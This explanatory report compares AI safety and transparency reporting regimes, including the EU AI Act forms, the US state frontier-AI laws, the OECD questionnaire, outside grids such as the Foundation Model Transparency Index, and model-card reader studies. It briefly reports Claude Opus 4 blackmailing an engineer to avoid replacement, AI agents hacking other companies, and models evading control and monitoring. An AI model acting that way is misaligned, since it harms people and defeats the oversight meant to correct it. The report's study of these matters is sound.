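How much this matters depends on the reader. A researcher studying bias needs to know how the developer chose its data, whereas a photographer who wants to know whether a company copied her website needs the list of sources. Developers can also give boilerplate more easily when asked for reasons than when asked for names. California already requires them to describe how their datasets further the system's purpose, and almost any company could answer that its data makes the system more capable. To learn more, someone would probably have to question the developer or inspect its records.

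### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not examine whether particular works were in the training data.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which can't be right, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

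Some of the requests concerned the safety and security of advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. The office required these companies to provide summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Mondaq, incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies can lead to fines, and the office can conduct its own evaluation of a model if the information is insufficient.

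The AI Office thus began with missing forms, the easiest failure to prove. Vaguely completed forms are harder to act on, because the law requires only a "sufficiently detailed" summary and the Commission's notice mentions a narrative version of the domain list. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries. The lab treats low grades as a sign of possible breaches, but the office has not adopted the lab's grading scale.

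The Commission has time to pursue such cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that draft rules from October would give it five years to impose a fine, and that any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of 10 years. But the Commission also needs resources for other matters. In October, its AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

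The Commission designed the form largely for copyright holders, but they have no easy way to complain when a developer fills it in poorly. The AI Office's general complaints tool excludes the obligations on general-purpose models, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. A separate channel covers those obligations, but only for companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. The Commission encourages copyright holders to use mediation or their national courts, where a list of crawled domains would be useful evidence.

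## Laws and codes that list contents but leave the layout open

The EU has a form for reporting training data, but there is no equivalent for safety evidence. Since 2025 the EU, three American states and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have each listed what AI developers should report about risk. Most of these lists work like reporting checklists and let each developer decide how much to write and which tests to run.

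### The EU's Model Report

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what goes into the Model Report, which a signatory normally gives the EU's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market:

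- a description of the model, its versions, its expected uses and the principles it should follow
- the company's reasons for finding the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all test results relevant to the risks, the methods behind them, and the safeguards
- any reports from outside evaluators, and the reasons for choosing those evaluators
- anything about the model that changes the risks more widely, such as a new training technique

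The Code deals with the main gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the company reports from spring 2025, including the lack of sample questions. It requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

Random selection stops a company from showing only flattering examples, but five runs can miss occasional misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 20, five random runs have a 23% chance of including a case, while 90 have a 99% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must hand over any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

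The Code leaves the layout to the company. Its items come in numbered groups, which many companies will probably turn into chapters, but they don't have to. Companies also choose their own benchmarks and test setups, within a general standard of rigour that includes large enough samples. Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, could both comply while counting right answers differently. The AI Office would know about the difference, because each company must explain its scoring, but the two scores would still not be comparable.

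Several exceptions add to the variety. A company can refer to documents that the AI Office already has instead of repeating them, which the STREAM checklist doesn't allow. Smaller companies can give less detail. A company that the office considers is acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must contain the reasons for going ahead, but not the test results behind them.

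The public gets much less information than the AI Office. A signatory has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. The gaps that Reed and colleagues found could therefore be filled for the AI Office but not for the public.

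### A fixed form without safety results

The Code also includes a fixed format, the *Model Documentation Form*. It has dates, tick boxes and text fields for details such as the model's size, licence, training data and energy use. It recommends a length for many of the text fields, from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on the training process. It has no field for the results of safety tests.

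Crosses beside each field show who may receive the answer: the AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build products on the model. The level of detail can also differ by recipient. The AI Office can learn the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) to two significant figures, while the others get a range. Models with 110 billion and 490 billion parameters would look the same size to them, because both fall between 100 billion and 500 billion.

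Some fields on the form specify a unit but not how to measure. For example, developers report how much computation their model uses to produce answers, but each chooses its own task and hardware. If Alder measured the computation used to generate 100,000 tokens and Birch measured it for 10,000, Birch's figure would be roughly a tenth of Alder's even if the two models were equally efficient. The form also calls for a description of the task, so a careful reader could correct for this difference.

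Signatories must record the information, but they don't have to use the form. The Code's transparency chapter says they "may choose" to complete it (*General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025, reproduced by the online archive AGORA). *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu, wrongly describes the form as compulsory. The chapter doesn't require signatories to publish the information, but it encourages them to consider doing so.

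Even the largest developers do not have to follow the same rules. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories of the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list. If an official asked OpenAI and xAI for the same information, OpenAI could send a completed form and xAI a document of its own design.

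### Three states with nearly the same list

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, though some of its duties start a year later (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as using one core template.

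The laws apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California text, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases such a model. Seven items are basic: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise four things:

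- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took under its own safety framework

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* list the same items almost word for word. The California and New York legislatures both declared that "standardized" reporting was needed, but neither prescribed a format. In all three states, a developer can comply by putting the information in a system card or model card.

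Developers must publish these reports "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites. This requirement applies to the report as a whole, so a developer could still put its most worrying result on page 170. All three laws also prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A court might one day apply that prohibition to a buried result, but none of the laws specifies where results must appear.

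The states share a definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by giving expert help with weapons, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. But each developer sets its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose that risk. If two developers both conclude that the risk is low, they are considering the same kind of disaster but may have used very different standards of evidence.

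The laws come closest to fixed forms for filings that give the public little information about safety. New York and Illinois will each prescribe the form of a statement listing a large developer's names, offices, owners and contacts. All three states must set up a way to report critical safety incidents, with fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Those fields would be fairly easy to compare across companies, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the states will publish only anonymised, aggregated information. Large developers also send the states confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

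One of two requirements Illinois adds is that large developers must provide their four risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The law does not define the format or name any fields. Alder could publish a spreadsheet with one row per test and Birch a text file with four paragraphs of prose, and software could read both but not match their contents. The EvalEval Coalition's program had similar trouble just matching the names of benchmarks. The rule also does not cover the seven basic items, such as the release date and languages, which would be the easiest to turn into data.

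Illinois's other addition is a yearly outside audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest. By disclosing conflicts, audit reports would clearly improve on the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored. However, an auditor could find that Alder and Birch had both complied even if their tests had nothing in common.

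### The OECD's questionnaire

The OECD is the only one of these bodies that asks companies a shared set of questions and publishes the answers. Its voluntary *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is based on the code of conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large economies started in 2023. The framework turns the code's 11 actions into structured questions. Its first round, in 2025, produced 25 reports. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, a streamlined form meant to attract smaller companies, in May 2026.

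According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one of the scheme's aims is to make measures against risk comparable. The questions in the earlier version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, were not well suited to that. The first asks how the organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, so each company starts by choosing its own terms. Another is a yes-or-no question about whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. A company that read one incident report a year and a company with a team studying hundreds could both truthfully answer yes.

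These questions are about a company's general practices, not one model's test results, so the answers can't show that one model is more dangerous than another. The answers are more useful for finding out which practices are common. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) uses the first round of answers to describe how developers handle risk. Companies can also submit reports at any time, so two sets of answers may describe practices from different months.

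The table compares the instruments. All of them list topics, and none fixes the safety tests or the conditions for running them.

| Instrument | Layout | Who sees the version without cuts | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | Free | AI Office, except where national security law forbids it | Details of results; sensitive commercial or security information |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Fixed but optional | AI Office, for items it requests | Everything, unless the developer publishes it |
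| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Free | Nobody outside the company automatically | Trade secrets; details that could harm security or public safety |
| Illinois SB 315 | Free, with machine-readable summaries | Outside auditor, from 2028 | The same as in California |
| OECD questionnaire | Fixed questions | No separate version | Anything the company leaves out of its answers |

### Two developers and one duty

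All three state laws count a model's evasion of human control as a possible source of catastrophe, but they leave developers free to report on it differently, as two sets of documents from autumn 2026 show. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic briefly updated the argument from its earlier risk report, while Google put a full alignment assessment of Gemini 4 Argon in a safety report separate from the model card.

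Either approach would probably satisfy a law that requires a summary of the assessment and its results. To compare them, a reader would need Anthropic's risk report as well as its card, and would have to know which of Google's two documents to open. A required heading would not make the comparison much easier, because an update to an argument and a full set of tests are different kinds of evidence.

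Readers can't tell from the required contents whether the laws applied to these models. That depends on how much computation the developer used for training, and SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report to include that figure. The EU's form has a field for it, but the field is marked only for the AI Office and national authorities. A card that the law requires can therefore look the same as a voluntary one.

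### What developers withhold

Even if a future law gave Alder and Birch the same headings, measures and tests, their reports could still differ in what they withheld. In all three states, a developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and it must keep the full text for five years. In Illinois, the auditor will be able to see the unredacted documents, while the state agency and the attorney general will receive a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

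When a developer describes a redaction, readers learn that something is missing, but usually not whether it would have made the developer look better or worse. The non-profit METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report. In its October 2026 review, METR said these examples made it think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Its best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

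A reader with only the public version could not have made that correction, and a better layout would not have helped. If Birch had withheld nothing and its monitoring looked slightly worse than Alder's in the public versions, a reader might rank the two companies in the wrong order. An outsider who has read both full versions can warn readers about this without revealing the examples, as METR did for one company. To compare several developers this way, the same reviewer would need similar access to all of them.

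Developers can also leave things out without redacting anything. The state laws require summaries of risk assessments, and a summary omits most of its source. If Alder writes a paragraph about its monitoring and leaves out its three worst failures, it has redacted nothing, so the duty to explain redactions probably doesn't apply. The ban on misleading statements might, but only if someone who knew about the failures complained or investigated. A field for "the most serious failure found" would be harder to evade than a field for "results", although Alder would still decide which failure was the most serious.

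Under the EU's Code, officials should get nearly everything in the Model Report, but signatories don't have to tell the public what they removed from the summary. In California, the public should at least learn that a redaction exists and roughly why, but the state doesn't automatically receive the full text. California's rule is more useful for comparing developers from public documents, because readers can compare the number and kind of redactions.

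### Prospects for a common format

None of these laws or codes sets a date for a common safety-report format. The White House has deadlines, but for other safety measures. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Under the timetable Reuters reported in December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

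Internal controls are the checks a company applies to its own work, so shared standards for them need not produce a shared report. Such standards could still help readers compare the six companies if auditors examined them all against the same minimum standards and published the findings. How much this helped would depend largely on whether the standards were specific enough for a company to fail them.

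New York has the most direct route to a common format. The office that will enforce the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would improve safety and transparency. In Illinois, officials could publish a list of fields for the machine-readable summaries, though the law does not require it. In the EU, a taskforce of the Code's signatories, chaired by the AI Office, works on applying the Code coherently and could agree on a template for the Model Report.

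One state's format could spread to the others without new laws, because the required contents are almost identical. Morrison Foerster already advises developers preparing for Illinois to start from the documents they wrote for California or New York. A company that had to fill in New York's fields would have little reason to write a second report in a different order for California.

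## Scoring developers from outside with a common grid

Even if no state prescribes a format, researchers can write their own list of questions, apply it to every developer's published documents and score the answers. Several groups have done this, and their scores for the same company can differ widely.

### How the Transparency Index awards a point

The best-known grid is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere have published since 2023. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover its use after release.

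Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit. For one, the developer must disclose its five largest sources of public datasets. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its scores and could correct or add to its answers, which raised the average by almost 10 points. A company can earn some points for information it lacks if it says so and names the supplier that has it. A developer that rents its computers might do this for energy use.

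Seven companies wrote their own reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers wrote the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI from public sources, with help from an AI agent. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25.

Some of that gap reflects how open the companies are, but probably not most of it. Wan and colleagues picked out six indicators that an outsider can always check, such as whether anyone can download the model. On these, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5, a much narrower gap. A company that writes its own report can also reveal facts that no outsider could find.

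### The fall from 58 to 40

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two averages cover different sets of companies, and only nine were in both editions. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) nonetheless presents the drop as a decline in overall disclosure, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) cites it as evidence that companies have not improved.

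| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |

The average score of these nine companies fell by between five and just over six points, about a third of the reported drop. Most of the rest came from companies leaving and joining the Index. Five that had averaged roughly 63 points in 2024 left, and four others (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) joined with an average of 21.5.

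The researchers also changed how they collected information. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers wrote the reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Among the seven companies that wrote their own both years, the average score fell by less than two points. The drop was that small largely because of IBM and Writer, the only two of the seven whose scores did not fall.

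The indicators became stricter too. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. In 2024 a developer could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A company that repeated its 2024 answers could therefore have lost points. Nobody can tell from the totals how much of the remaining fall came from changes in conduct, or even whether the average company became less open.

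Individual answers are better evidence, and some did get worse. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. Mistral lost a point because the researchers assessed a downloadable model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, so its lower score reflects a change of product as much as a change in disclosure.

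Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, avoided the problem of changing questions by applying the same 24 indicators from 2025, all about the main stage of training, to 41 releases of downloadable models. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Developers lost 38 points and gained 28, a net loss of 10 out of a possible 576, or 1.7%. This points to a real but small decline. The result does not cover closed models such as Claude, or safety tests.

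The 2025 edition still appears to be the latest, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, from November 2026, relies on it. Wan and colleagues designed the data indicators to match the EU's training-data form and expected the law to raise scores from 2026. A new edition could test that prediction if it kept the same indicators.

### Grok 3 on two grids

The AI Transparency Atlas uses software to score models on 36 items. For each item, the software searches the web for documentation, and three language models classify the information as detailed, superficial or absent by majority vote. Mamirov and colleagues built the Atlas to cover many models cheaply, and scoring 50 of them cost less than $3.

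The paper says superficial statements receive lower scores, but according to the project's website, AI Transparency Atlas, an item earns full marks if the information is present and none if it is absent. The site's section scores for Grok 3, multiplied by their weights, add up to 75.5 out of 100.

| Section | Weight | Grok 3's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | 15 | 90% | 13.5 |
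| Inputs and outputs | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| Data | 15 | 60% | 9 |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| Intended use | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Critical risk | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Safety evaluation | 25 | 64% | 16 |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | 100% | 4 |

In the Index, xAI scored 14 out of 100 for the same model. xAI did not submit a report and both groups relied on public sources, so private information can't explain the difference.

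The Atlas weights don't explain the gap either. If all eight sections counted equally, Grok 3 would still score 75.5, and no weighting could bring it below 40, its lowest section score. The gap comes from the questions and from what counts as an answer, as the closest matches between the two grids show.

| Subject | Index | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0 of 20 | 60% |
| Basic facts about the model | 0 of 4 | 90% |
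| Computing resources | 1 of 9 | 40% |
| Risks and mitigations | 0 of 10 | 64% to 100% |
| Permitted or intended uses | 3 of 5 | 50% |

xAI's other ten Index points were for how it released the model (four), its rules for the model's behaviour (three), protections for products built on the model (two) and capability tests (one). The Atlas has few questions on most of these subjects.

The Atlas scores data on three items: the training dataset (7 points), how the developer processed it (6) and a "knowledge count" (2), which probably means the date when the model's knowledge ends. Grok 3 scored 60%, or nine of the 15 points. Because the site awards all or none of an item's points, Grok 3 must have earned the 7 and the 2, which means it got full marks for describing its training dataset. To earn points on the Index, xAI would have had to give specifics, such as its five largest sources of public,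 licensed or AI-generated data. A developer that wrote only that its model learned from public web pages could earn seven points on the Atlas and none on the Index.

The score for model details has a similar explanation. Grok 3 lost only 1.5 of the 15 points, so it must have received the four points for architecture. The comparable indicator in the Index requires all the basic properties together, including the model's size.

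Grok 3's perfect score for critical risk is harder to believe. That category covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, child safety and privacy. The Future of Life Institute found no card for Grok 3 in mid-2025, yet GPT-5, whose card describes extensive safety tests, scored 80%. The software also searches blog posts and code repositories, so it may have counted outsiders' tests or documents about later Grok models toward Grok 3's score. Some of those documents may have appeared after the Index researchers finished collecting information.

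The Atlas total is therefore closer to a count of the subjects on which the software found something online. The Index total counts more specific facts, so it is the better guide to what xAI had disclosed about Grok 3. But it is out of date as a guide to xAI today. The company earned no point on the Index for the size of Grok 3's data, but it ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

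### Twelve safety frameworks

A grid can also cover what companies promise. A safety framework is a developer's policy for managing severe risks from all its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated 12 of these frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earned a higher score than a phrase such as "we may consider".

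The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the highest-scoring practice found at any of the companies for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
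| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

This is a good argument against companies that call stronger commitments impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each commitment. It works best for governance. A company can appoint an executive in charge of risk without any new science, yet only Anthropic described such a role in detail. The low combined figure for analysing risks suggests that no company in the industry has a thorough method for others to copy.

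The 54% is probably somewhat too high. Marking involves judgement, so taking the best of 12 marks on each of 65 criteria favours marks where the raters were too generous. The score also covers only written commitments. A company could commit to a threshold for dangerous capabilities that is far too high, and these criteria would not detect it. They also don't show whether companies keep their commitments. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results.

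Two other details affect how to read the ranking. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. The raters assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### What a total conceals

NVIDIA and xAI both scored 16% overall for their frameworks. NVIDIA scored 14% for identifying risks and 14% for treating them, while xAI scored 22% for identifying risks and 5% for treating them. Compared with NVIDIA's framework, xAI's does more to describe the dangers and much less to explain what the company would do about them.

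A total score can also put companies in the wrong order for a reader who cares more about some indicators than others. Google scored six points higher than OpenAI on the Index, but OpenAI scored higher on both groups of indicators that deal most directly with safety.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Index | 41 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Data acquisition | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Risks | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
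| Mitigations in the model | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

All Index indicators count equally, so publishing a roadmap of future products adds as much to a developer's score as reporting a risk test before release. Equal weighting is itself a choice, and a reader who prefers different weights has to work from the separate scores.

Developers with close totals can also disclose different things. Google and Amazon finished two points apart on the Index, but they differed on 18 points, 10 earned only by Google and eight only by Amazon. A total can stay the same while the disclosures behind it change. Islam and Zaman gave two successive versions of OLMo, an open model, 17 points out of 24 each. The newer version gained three points, including one for hardware, and lost three, including one for the amount of computation in the final training run.

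Even the ranking of well-known companies depends on the grid. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while a rival rating, AI Lab Watch, gives them 5% and 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the frameworks' text, whereas others also count model cards and safety research. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for AI in the German public sector, includes 21 questions based on the EU AI Act. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 31 of 42 points on these questions, tying for third among 39 models, but the AI Accountability Lab gave Microsoft's EU form for the same model a D and an F.

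### Writing to the indicators

The best argument for outside grids is that they have led companies to disclose new information. Every company that returned for the 2024 Index revealed something it had not published before, and the average company did so on 16.6 indicators. In 2025, only two companies disclosed what their models had cost to build. IBM reported about $10 million for Granite, with a breakdown of the spending, and Writer reported $7 million to $8 million for its own model. Scoring each indicator separately also shows a company exactly what to fix, which may have helped AI21 Labs go from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

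The objection is that companies will learn to write what earns points. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the Atlas, where a developer could concentrate on the two safety sections that account for 45% of the score. They expect the demand for detailed information to prevent this, but an all-or-nothing rule that gives full credit whenever an item is present would not prevent it.

IBM certainly wrote its answers with the indicators in mind. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave companies example answers for the first time, and almost every IBM answer copied the examples' format. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the Index's history. But copying a format is harmless if the answer contains the facts, as IBM's breakdown of its costs did.

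AI21 Labs' answers on hardware are better evidence for the objection. In 2024 the company listed 768 Nvidia chips of one type and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% of them from Nvidia. It still received the point for this indicator, although it disclosed less. That may not have been deliberate, but a yes-or-no indicator gives a company no reason to disclose more than the minimum.

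Boilerplate is less useful to developers when the questions are specific. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's entry was a stock sentence saying that the information was proprietary, which scores no points. Google and Amazon acknowledged withholding information on 30 and 33 indicators, respectively.

Companies can also decline to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that refused. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to other businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses.

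Low grades have not stopped companies from weakening their commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got more than a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, and that the evaluators found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from earlier safety promises. There is no ungraded group of developers to compare them with, so we can't tell whether they would have retreated further without the grades.

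## How readers use model cards and where developers place bad news

Researchers who study reporting formats mostly look at what developers write. Few have watched anyone read it.

### Twenty analysts and one model card

For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning in their jobs but had no university training in it. Half programmed at least weekly, and the other half rarely or never did. The analysts thought aloud while reading a Hugging Face card for a small language model that does sentiment analysis, labeling sentences as positive or negative. They then watched a demonstration of an interactive version and explored it themselves.

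Eight of the 20 analysts could not correctly say what the model did from the standard card alone. Four thought it was a general tool for sorting text, two thought the older model it was built on did the same job, one mistook a dataset for the model, and one gave no answer. Three of the analysts who answered correctly were unsure.

They had trouble partly because they had to combine two cards, one for the original model and one for the adapted version. Developers of far larger models create a similar difficulty when they split a release across several documents, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon.

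The interactive version had a short, highlighted summary of the model's purpose, with the technical details hidden until a reader opened them. It also had warnings, charts and a box for testing new sentences. Eighteen analysts found it easier to understand, and 13 said the layout helped. But all of them had already read the standard card and seen a demonstration, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same model a second time. Crisan and colleagues also changed the wording, graphics and layout together, so nobody can tell how much the layout contributed.

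Neither version prompted the analysts to think much about risk. The interactive card had sample sentences and scores for groups defined by race, gender and similar traits, but only four analysts thought these might start a discussion. One thought "bias" was a technical term for overfitting (when a model fits its training data too closely), not discrimination. Another asked how anyone was supposed to know which uses were unintended. A compulsory ethics heading would have led these readers to the right passage but wouldn't have helped them understand it.

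In an earlier round, Crisan and colleagues showed designs to ten experts. One was impressed by the score for a particular group until noticing how few examples it was based on. Another insisted that cards stay standardised and that interactive results look different from the rest, because each reader's own experiments are subjective. That would help keep cards comparable, since two people who test different sentences may form different impressions of the same model.

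### Downloads as a measure of reading

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 74% had a section on training, 17% on limitations and 15% on evaluation. Only 2% had a section on environmental impact, and model-building software had generated 85% of those.

The average model card had 191 words, which takes about 46 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. A typical system card takes about two hours to read. One of the analysts in the 2022 interviews expected to lose patience after searching for an answer for 30 to 40 seconds.

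Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a co-author from Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each new card took about 40 minutes to write and had roughly 600 words. The researchers compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and used 92 similar models as controls.

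| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Models that received a card | 26 | 16 |
| Change in weekly downloads | +2.2% | +29.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.5% to 5.9% | 10.6% to 47.5% |
| Change among the controls | +2.4% | Not statistically significant |

The new cards made no visible difference in the first batch. Small samples are a more likely reason for the disagreement between batches than the Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden an effect. A few models that happened to become popular could account for much of a 29% rise among 16. The batches were uploaded only a week apart, and the holiday fell in the three weeks after each upload. It should also have reduced downloads of the control models. The researchers call for larger, randomised studies.

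Even a reliable rise in downloads would be evidence that more people adopted a model, not that they read its card. A longer card might make the model easier to find in a search, or make it look better maintained to people who read no further than the first paragraph. An effective warning can also reduce downloads, as when a hospital reads that a model performs badly on older patients and chooses another one.

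*Learning From the Best* (2026), a more recent study of popularity, has the same limit. It examines what popular Hugging Face models have in common, including the length of their cards and the presence of links and code. Of 18 popular cards read for the study, 12 had passages on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. But its statistical measures did not distinguish long cards that explain a model's limitations from other long cards, so the study could not show whether candour attracts users or puts them off.

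### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how the layout of a safety report on a leading AI model affects what readers notice. The closest is *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), which compares a short card with a full report on the risks and benefits of an AI use. It draws on 65 responses from AI developers, 65 from compliance experts and 105 from ordinary people. On average, all three groups did their tasks faster and better with the card. Developers also gave the card a usability score of 67, against 59 for the report.

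This is good evidence that a short document can serve readers better than a long one. It is weaker evidence for a fixed format, because the card was both shorter and differently arranged. Some participants also found it too simple for complex decisions, and judging whether a developer has shown that a model is safe is among the most complex.

Other studies measure preference. In a pilot study in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), practitioners preferred a restructured model card to the original 93.5% of the time for quick understanding and 96.8% of the time for consulting later. Prospective users of *Evaluation Cards* were also enthusiastic, and one called the time it saved "huge". But people can prefer a tidy page and still overlook the most important information on it. To find out whether this happened, the researchers would have had to ask what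 readers remembered.

### The blackmail test on page 27

Without such experiments, the best available evidence is what happened to particular findings after publication. The most famous finding is from May 2025. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in scenarios where it learned that a model with different values would replace it. Claude usually began with ethical appeals but was more willing than earlier models to blackmail an engineer.

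The blackmail appears on page 27 of the roughly 120-page card, according to Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard*, an article for the AI-testing company Promptfoo. TechCrunch and the BBC still put the blackmail in their headlines within days.

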